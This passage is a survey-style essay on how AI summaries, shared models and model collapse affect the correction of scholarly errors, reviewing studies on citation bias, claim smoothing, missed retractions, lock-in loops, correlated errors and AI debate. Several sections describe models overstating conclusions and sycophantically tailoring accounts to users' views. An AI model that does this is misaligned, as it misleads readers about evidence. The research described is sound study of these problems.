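An error is machine-decidable if a program can always determine whether it is there. An invalid step in a formal proof is the clearest example. But Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists, even in first-order logic. So if a program searches for a contradiction and finds none, there may still be one.

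Other errors are machine-detectable, meaning that a program can find many of them but may miss some or raise false alarms. The program's most useful reports include a counterexample or a derivation that anyone can check. A person must confirm the other reports, and some errors remain a matter of judgment even after everyone has seen the evidence.

| Error | Example | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
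| Invalid step in a formal proof | Any step that Lean rejects | Decide every case |
| False general claim | Walter's assumption about groups | Often find a counterexample, which settles the matter |
| Contradictory premises | Gödel's axioms | Often derive the contradiction, which settles the matter |
| Mistake in an ordinary paper | A wrong formula | Report it, with some false alarms |
| Formal statement that misses the author's meaning | Fermat's theorem with zero allowed | Point out the difference, but only people know what they meant |
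| Doubtful premise | Anselm's remaining premise | Show what follows from it |

Researchers can sometimes make it easier to settle whether a claim is wrong by stating it more exactly, as Ayer did. Greater exactness would not be enough for Gettier's cases. A program could check the logic, but readers would still have to judge whether Smith has knowledge.

Correcting errors about the physical world usually also requires new observations. If anyone had written about the problem, Palmer might have learned from a language model that he was using the wrong stain to look for bacteria in the stomach, but somebody would still have had to stain the samples again.

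## What do AI summaries do to dissent and corrections?

A warning about Palmer's stain would have helped only if the model had included it in its answer. Anyone who summarizes research has to decide which works to include, how strongly to state their findings and whether to mention objections. People who read only the summary can't see which papers and caveats are missing. If the summary omits a correction, they will probably keep believing the error, even if specialists gave it up years ago.

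Human reviewers make the same decisions, sometimes badly. One review article seems to have passed the falsified omega-3 results on to 18 other publications. But if reviewers leave out different things, a reader who consults several of them has a fair chance of finding an objection. Whether consulting several AI models also helps depends on how similar their choices are.

### Which papers get in

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models cite the same papers. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, reassigned the years at random and hid the citation counts, so that models could not simply pick famous work. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 requests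 for a short review or position piece. Each request came with 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and a limit of ten citations. Without this limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

With the limit, the twelve papers that a model cited most received 23 to 30 per cent of its citations. Random choice would have given the top twelve 15.6 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent that an even split would give, because chance alone leads to some papers being cited more than others.

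The papers that a model never cited are stronger evidence of a fixed preference. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, although each paper came up about 30 times. A model that picked ten of 30 papers at random each time would pass over any given paper two times in three, so the chance of passing over it 30 times in a row is (2/3)³⁰, or about 5 in a million. Some papers came up less often, which raises the average chance to about 3 in 100,000. Even then, a model choosing at random would leave at least one of the 120 papers uncited in only about one experiment in 300.

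The models also favoured much the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper, then compared the models. The average correlations were 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. When a request offered the models a paper, all eleven left it out 19 per cent of the time. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened about 1 per cent of the time. Asking several models therefore does less than a reader might expect to recover what one of them left out. Even the best mixture of models kept about 55 per cent of the average model's excess concentration.

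The preference depends mostly on what the abstract says. GPT-5 mini still favoured the same papers after other models had paraphrased every title and abstract. The models tended to prefer papers on core methods and theory over applied work. The displayed author names and years accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mainly because of the surnames, which were invented and carried no information about the papers.

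Eight experts did the same task for 53 of the requests, and their combined choices looked random. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models' preference is not simply what any competent reader would find in the abstracts. The comparison is weak because one person completed 41 of the 53 requests. A tired or careless reader would also have produced random-looking choices, and a careful one might be expected to favour some papers consistently. The choices still looked random when that person was left out, but only 12 requests remained.

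The models' shared preference would slow correction if the papers they all pass over included refutations of the ones they cite, but it would do no harm if they were all choosing the best papers. The experiment was not designed to test either possibility, and it covered only one topic.

The choice of papers can also change the argument of a review. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 280 papers on how food systems change. The model wrote one review from the papers it selected and another from the papers the researchers selected. The two selections overlapped by only 20 per cent. The review based on the model's selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and paid attention to power, although nobody had asked for either approach. The researchers' selection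 included more work from outside the dominant Western research community. The comparison does not show which review was more accurate.

### How strongly to state a finding

A summary can also include the right paper but overstate its findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a summary might turn a finding about some patients in a trial into a statement about patients in general, change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation.

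Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Instructing the model to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

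Some of these changes are harmless. If a large, representative trial showed that a drug lowered blood pressure, it is usually fair to write that the drug lowers blood pressure. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original and did not judge whether the broader claim was justified. But critics often start from a study's limits, such as who took part and for how long, and readers can't question limits that the summary leaves out.

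Language models may broaden conclusions because they overrate the credibility of broad statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated broad conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* project, models can also adapt a summary to suit the user's attitudes, so a theory's defender and its critic may get different accounts of the same paper.

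The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with references. They looked for "smoothing", in which a report's conclusion is more decisive than its sources support.

To measure it, they extracted each report's main conclusions and had one AI agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for exceptions and contrary evidence. A language model then compared each conclusion with the agents' findings and scored it from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. One report advised that AI systems learning new tasks should protect their old knowledge only loosely, without permanently freezing any part of the network, even though its sources contained evidence that freezing also works.

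These are the results for one of four sets of questions. A score of 3 or more counts as materially overstated, and 4 or more as severely overstated:

| System | Conclusions materially overstated | Conclusions severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
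| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The exact percentages are uncertain, because a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62 per cent of the scores of 3 or more. Overstatement was most common when the question was which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because the system then had to justify a choice. Scholars ask such questions while a dispute is still open, so they may miss objections just when they most need them. The result also fits the finding that citations drafted by models contain less disagreement than those written by human authors.

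### Retractions that models miss

Retractions should be the easiest corrections to include in a summary, because a journal has already declared the paper unreliable. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. All the articles had drawn heavy attention online, so there was a good chance that the training data included news of the retractions.

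GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions, Gemma 3 recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19. Even when the models recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. All three missed the same 125 articles. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number would have been 98, so asking another model would again have helped less than it would if the models' answers were unrelated.

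In about 49,000 usable answers about the full texts of other articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 55 times, although they sometimes invented a detailed retraction notice to go with it. They nearly always identified a retraction when the title began with the word "RETRACTED". Many of the wrong answers said that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were looking for a label instead of recalling what they had learned. A different question might have produced better answers.

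Most users never ask whether a paper has been retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a study of 93 retracted articles on stem cells, ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted work, while DeepSeek did so only once. DeepSeek's lower number may not reflect caution, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article a question was about.

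AI tools designed for research can also make mistakes with retracted articles. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted one, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight of the articles. The research tools Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS did so for none. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these three tools may rely on databases that are rarely updated.

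### A disease that nobody has

An error can also start with a deliberate invention. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how claims from the web end up in language models. In early 2024, her team posted two blog articles and two preprints about "bixonimania", an invented condition said to cause sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. The lead author's name meant roughly "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

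Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as intriguing and relatively rare, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. These answers are less surprising where users had asked about the disease by name, as some did. But Osmanovic Thunström also got a chatbot to suggest bixonimania by describing only symptoms and habits. In Scientific American's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbot suggested it only after ruling out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies.

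Researchers then cited the preprints, evidently without reading them. One paper in the medical journal *Cureus*, a study of dark skin around the eyes, presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, which is plausible, though it is an impression rather than a measurement. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, about two years after the preprints appeared. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision.

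This error was unusually easy to correct, because the people who invented the disease could say they had made it up. If they had made an honest mistake, somebody would have had to gather evidence that the disease did not exist.

### Agreement without evidence

Hu calls the general problem synthetic consensus, in which a claim seems credible mainly because papers, databases and AI systems keep repeating it, without independent evidence. Hu gives three conditions for it: people reuse the claim without checking the evidence, the claim appears in several kinds of source, and each reuse makes it look more legitimate. Bixonimania met all three on a small scale as it spread from blogs and preprints to chatbots and a journal.

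Summaries that repeat one study can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false, and the study finds evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds are then 4 to 1 in the claim's favour. Two more independent studies with the same result would raise them to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4). Two summaries of the first study would leave the odds at 4 to 1, but a reader who doesn't trace them back to it would see three sources that agree.

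Liebig's theory of muscle spread through textbooks and dietary tables without AI, but Hu argues that errors used to spread slowly, which gave critics time to respond. Now paper mills, businesses that sell fake or worthless papers, supply errors faster than editors can remove them. Language models can then repeat the claims almost effortlessly, and other models may learn from the result. Hu cites research in which models trained indiscriminately on generated text lost the rarer parts of the original material. Minority views are rare almost by definition, so they could be among the first to disappear. But developers can choose their training data, and the research does not show how much dissent current models have lost.

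Hu also warns against the opposite mistake of treating dissent as evidence. A lone critic may be wrong, and a summary that gave every objection equal space would mislead readers about settled questions. In both cases, how far to trust a claim depends on whether somebody has checked it independently.

### Getting corrections into databases and models

Hu wants publishers and AI companies to build a shared system, which he calls a propagation layer, to carry corrections wherever the original claims have gone. Parts of it exist. Crossmark flags show whether an article has changed since publication, Retraction Watch keeps a database of retractions, and the standards body NISO has issued recommendations for communicating retractions. But Hu finds that adoption is patchy and that AI models are largely outside the system. The publishers' association STM is pressing for AI products to include corrections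 and retractions, and a coalition called United2Act coordinates action against paper mills. Hu takes part in both and acknowledges that this may make him optimistic.

Training is the least promising way to get a retraction into a model's answer. A model cannot learn from its training data about later retractions, and Thelwall's results suggest that it often fails to learn about earlier ones. Labels work much better, but only on copies that somebody has updated, and for years no online copy of the omega-3 trial had a label. The most reliable method is probably to have a program look up every reference in a retraction database before the user sees the answer, which could catch even a retraction from the day before.

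Developers would have more reason to do this if tests rewarded it. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI research systems:

1 − (retracted works used as support without a warning ÷ all works used as support).

A report that relies on 40 papers, two of them retracted, would score 0.95 if it gave no warning. It could discuss a retracted paper as history without losing points. Because retractions are rare, the score is informative mainly for topics with many retracted papers. If journals had retracted one in 500 of the papers a system might cite, a system that never checked for retractions would still score about 0.998 on average.

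A retraction database also covers only a small part of what a field has corrected. Journals seldom retract a paper because its main result failed to replicate, and nobody would retract Ayer's definition of meaning because Church refuted it. An AI tool that only looks up whether a paper was retracted will miss corrections like these. To include them in a summary, it has to link a claim to the later work that disputes it.

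### When a model finds what a reader would miss

Human readers often miss retractions, as the many unwitting citations to the omega-3 trial suggest. In 2025, ChatGPT 5 fully handled eight of 15 retracted articles when asked directly. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but a hurried author who doesn't think to check for retractions would probably do better with a model that can search the web than without one. Thelwall, too, limits his conclusions to models that cannot go online.

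A web search is not enough if the model doesn't read what it finds. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent. For the rest, the systems relied on short extracts from the search results, where a study's limits may not appear. The researchers therefore gave both models the full texts, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The share of materially overstated conclusions changed as follows:

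| | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| With full texts only | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Models can also find objections when instructed to look for them. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two systems the evidence that the supporting and sceptical agents had collected, and asked them to revise their reports. On criteria written by experts, Luna's average score rose from 68.3 to 72.7 and Sonnet 5's from 64.4 to 76.4. Sonnet 5 improved more with this evidence than with the full documents, which were about five times as long.

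The case that AI could help people find neglected papers is more speculative. A model with a good search tool can look for a paper by its content, even if few people have cited it. With such a tool, a botanist around 1900 could have described the three-to-one ratio in hybrid peas and asked whether anyone had seen it before, instead of hoping to find Mendel in a bibliography. But the botanist would have needed to ask that specific question. If asked only for the most important work on plant hybrids, the model might well have left Mendel out, as most human experts would have.

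Lahlou and colleagues think that users can fix most of the faults in AI reviews with better instructions, but only if they know the field well enough to notice them. People usually acquire that knowledge by reading the literature, which is the work they hoped to avoid. Developers could help by having the AI search for objections automatically. The drawback would be length. The reports that Luna and Sonnet 5 revised with the agents' evidence were two to three times as long as the originals, and people ask for summaries because they want something short.

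## What happens when everyone relies on the same few models?

People who doubt an AI summary can ask a colleague or look for a critic who disagrees, but both may have consulted the same model. Turnover and debate can correct errors because people differ. Newcomers have not all absorbed the old view, and critics notice flaws that its defenders miss. If newcomers, defenders and critics all take advice from a handful of AI models, these differences may shrink.

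### A new generation overnight

Like a new generation of scholars, a new AI model has no reputation to protect and has never published a defence of the old view. But much of its training text repeats old claims, and earlier models wrote some of that text. People also rate its answers during training, and they are likely to prefer answers they already believe. Chemists in 1850, for example, would probably have approved of a fluent explanation of the mistaken theory that muscle burns itself for fuel. Ratings matter less in subjects such as programming, where developers can reward a model for passing a test.

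A field needs decades to replace its members, whereas a company can move all its users to a new model in a day. If the new model corrects an old mistake or introduces a new one, the change reaches everyone who asks at once. Human generations overlap for decades, so defenders of the old view can answer the newcomers. When a company withdraws a model, users can no longer get the old answers and may not notice that anything has changed.

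### Models that learn from models

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model learns only from the output of the one before, the models can gradually lose information about the original data. This process is known as model collapse.

Suppose that one text in a hundred defends a minority view, and that each new model learns from 100 texts by its predecessor. The chance that none of the 100 contains the view is 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), in which case no later model in the chain can learn it. With 1,000 texts, the view is very unlikely to disappear in a single generation. But over enough generations, chance will still eliminate either the minority or the majority view, and 99 times in 100 it will be the minority view, whether or not it is true. Similarly, if each model fits a bell curve to values drawn from its predecessor's curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero, as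 *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) explains.

Developers can keep the original data, however. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models did not collapse when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. In the example, the original text defending the minority view would stay in the collection, where any later model could learn from it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* mentions later work in which collapse persisted despite such mixing, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on the growing mixture can perform worse than one trained only on real data. Another remedy is to add new real data in every round, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes as effective.

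For a scholarly field, new real data means new experiments, observations and archival finds. Libraries also keep the old papers, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. More plausibly, a minority view would stay on record but make up a shrinking share of models' training data.

### When users and models learn from each other

Companies train models on what users say and prefer, and users learn from the models in turn. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when this loop could lock a whole community into a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI and many users estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors but are right on average. The AI combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines that report with their own measurements.

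The trouble is that users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. They count the same measurements twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The community becomes certain of a false value if

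(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise finds the truth.

The product on the left is the strength of the echo, the factor by which a measurement's total weight changes when it passes from a user to the AI and back to all the users. With 100 users and both weights at 0.07, each echo is about half as strong as the last, and the echoes die out. With both weights at 0.105, each echo is about 10 per cent stronger than the last, and after fifty round trips it carries more than a hundred times the weight of the original measurement. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh the echoes of the early ones. A group in Zollman's model can go wrong because its members stop testing the better treatment, whereas these users keep collecting good evidence after it has stopped making any difference.

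Lock-in at weights as low as about 0.1 depends on the AI adding up its users' beliefs as if each were separate evidence. If it treated the average of 100 users as a single opinion, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their equations leave out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, both of which could pull the community back towards the truth.

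The researchers looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on moral, political and religious ones. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

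Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and are not certain what caused the drops. Messages show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believe, and a loss of variety does not mean the remaining ideas are false. The researchers also simulated 100 users, whose opinions converged near one extreme. But the same small language model played both the users and their adviser, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

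An AI that told all its users the same thing would make them more alike, but a sycophantic one that agreed with each of them would leave their disagreements intact and make everyone more confident. Two rival scholars would go on arguing, each with an assistant that found reasons for the view they already held. Someone who wants criticism from a sycophantic model may have to present the work as somebody else's or ask directly for the strongest case against it.

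### The same wrong answer

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

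Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports on three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors hardly changed on this set of questions when the researchers used smaller models' results to adjust for some questions being harder than others.

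Adding weaker models to a group of strong ones can therefore be useful. Six leading models were worth only 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller ones raised this to 3.8. But greater independence did not always make the group more accurate. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better.

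A majority vote can also overrule a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

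Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models unanimously gave an answer marked as wrong on only six of 198 questions, and two of those were not genuine shared errors. In one of the genuine cases, all four models made the same assumption about an object's acceleration and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. A user who saw four matching calculations would have had little reason to check them.

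### Two AIs and a judge

In the card puzzle, one person who sees the answer can often convince the rest of the group, but a vote gives that person no chance to explain. Researchers have tested whether AI systems that argue against each other can help a judge find the truth, mainly to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The same method could also expose errors in scholarship.

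In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each copy argued for a different answer over three rounds. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask the AI questions.

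| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One AI arguing for an answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two AIs arguing for opposite answers | 88% | 76% |

When researchers made debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the change helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than the opponent. Making a lone consultant more persuasive made the judges less accurate.

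The debaters in this experiment had information that the judge lacked, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. In many scholarly disputes, though, both sides and their readers have the same papers but disagree about what the papers mean. Later experiments without hidden information have had mixed results.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, which many judges already had opinions about. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while a single adviser slightly lowered it. After a debate, AI judges that played the part of people with particular backgrounds were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

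In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, and a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker AI then judged whether each solution was correct. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and even a good objection doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it.

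In these experiments, a single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a quick check on a draft.

The largest recent comparison of human and AI judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and recruited 507 people for experiments of several kinds. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true and a false statement about it. These are some of the results:

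| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but not for the other two. People's accuracy did not improve when they heard only one side.

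About half of the improvement in the human result could have come from people who lost faith in a false belief without learning which statement was true, because guessing at random after the debate would have made them right half the time. Doubting a false belief is still useful, since it gives people a reason to look for better evidence.

In the experiments by Khan et al. and Carro et al., researchers assigned copies of one model different answers to defend. Assigning opposite sides guarantees that each answer is challenged, even if the copies would normally agree. But neither copy can raise an objection outside the model's knowledge. If the model had learned the same false assumption as everyone else, probably neither copy would have questioned it.

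### When models confer

Carro and colleagues also tested whether panels of judges did better than individuals. A vote among human judges was right 62.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 43.1 per cent before it. Discussion among the human judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

When AI judges conferred, they tended to shift towards the majority's answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority figure rose to 54 per cent. Without a consensus rule, lone judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer (26 per cent) than to correct a wrong one (18 per cent).

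Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent on panels of seven judges that mixed models from several companies, whereas panels of seven copies of Claude slipped from 51 to 48 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to change their answers if they were wrong than if they were right. However, the mixed panels included stronger models, and the researchers had given the judges on them different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had also assigned every AI judge on these panels a starting belief, which a model may give up more easily than a person gives up a real one.

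### Is science getting narrower?

If shared advisers make scientists more alike, the range of topics they study should shrink. Two very large studies appear to reach different conclusions about whether this is happening.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. A program placed each paper in an abstract space where similar papers are close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than samples of other papers, probably because AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations, which gave them a strong incentive to keep using it.

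Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe such papers as "lonely crowds". This lack of mutual citation may matter more for correcting errors than the loss of variety does. A crowded topic should be good for correction because many people can repeat one another's work, but only if they read it.

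By contrast, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported no sign that language models had made research more uniform. The researchers analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much the scientific terms in random pairs of papers differed. Variety hardly changed in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but the decline had begun long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. In the health and life sciences, variety seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

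The two results are compatible. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI as a research method with papers that did not, and most of their evidence concerns older techniques such as image recognition. The papers that used AI made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so even if they cluster tightly, they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole. Bekkerman and colleagues looked at all papers, including the many whose authors used a chatbot only to improve their English. They had only three years of data from after 2022, and two papers chosen at random have so little in common that a modest change could be hard to see.

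Neither study measures whether scientists still disagree, which matters most for correcting errors. Two papers that reach opposite conclusions about the same drug would count as almost identical because they use nearly the same terms.

Other evidence is also mixed. AI-based papers cover fewer topics and mostly use familiar methods of analysis, according to *When AI Meets Science* (2026). But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more novel papers. Both findings can be true, because each paper can be unusual while the whole collection becomes less varied. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a group more alike. On average, using AI seems to make people's work slightly more uniform, according to a review of 19 studies cited in *Doom Researching*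 (2026).

### Who learns to find the faults?

Newcomers are useful critics only if they can recognise mistakes, which they usually learn by doing the work themselves. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, 3.58 compared with 4.01. Junior scientists who used AI could also expect to lead their first project after 7.3 years instead of 8.7. Fewer people were therefore getting this training, and they spent less time on it. The faster promotions may partly reflect which young scientists chose to use AI, though, and most of these careers began before chatbots existed.

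Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that relying on AI may leave junior researchers with weaker skills, and cite a study in which people who depended on AI for programming understood the concepts less well. They also describe a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem, noticed that the draft omitted relevant earlier work and that a lemma rested on a false assumption, and had the model fix both. A beginner without those skills might have submitted the draft with the mistake still in it.

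But AI can also explain an unfamiliar field to people who could not otherwise enter it. Outsiders often moved into a star scientist's subfield only after the star had died, and some might come sooner if learning the field took less effort. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that scientists have worked across a wider range of fields since language models became common. The change was greatest among those whose writing showed the most signs of AI, but they were already more adventurous, so AI may have strengthened an existing habit.

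AI can also help people who don't write English easily. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of computer science papers from Asia grew by about 1,000 a year before 2023 and by about 4,500 a year afterwards. Growth in North America also rose, from about 1,200 to 3,500 a year, so help with English can explain only part of the increase.

The study of scientists' fields also suggests that some scientists now combine knowledge from several fields while relying less on specialist collaborators. An outsider can then challenge a field's shared assumptions more easily, but loses the person most likely to catch a beginner's mistake. A model may be a poor substitute for that person, since the AI reviewers of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals often didn't know the conventions of small specialisms.
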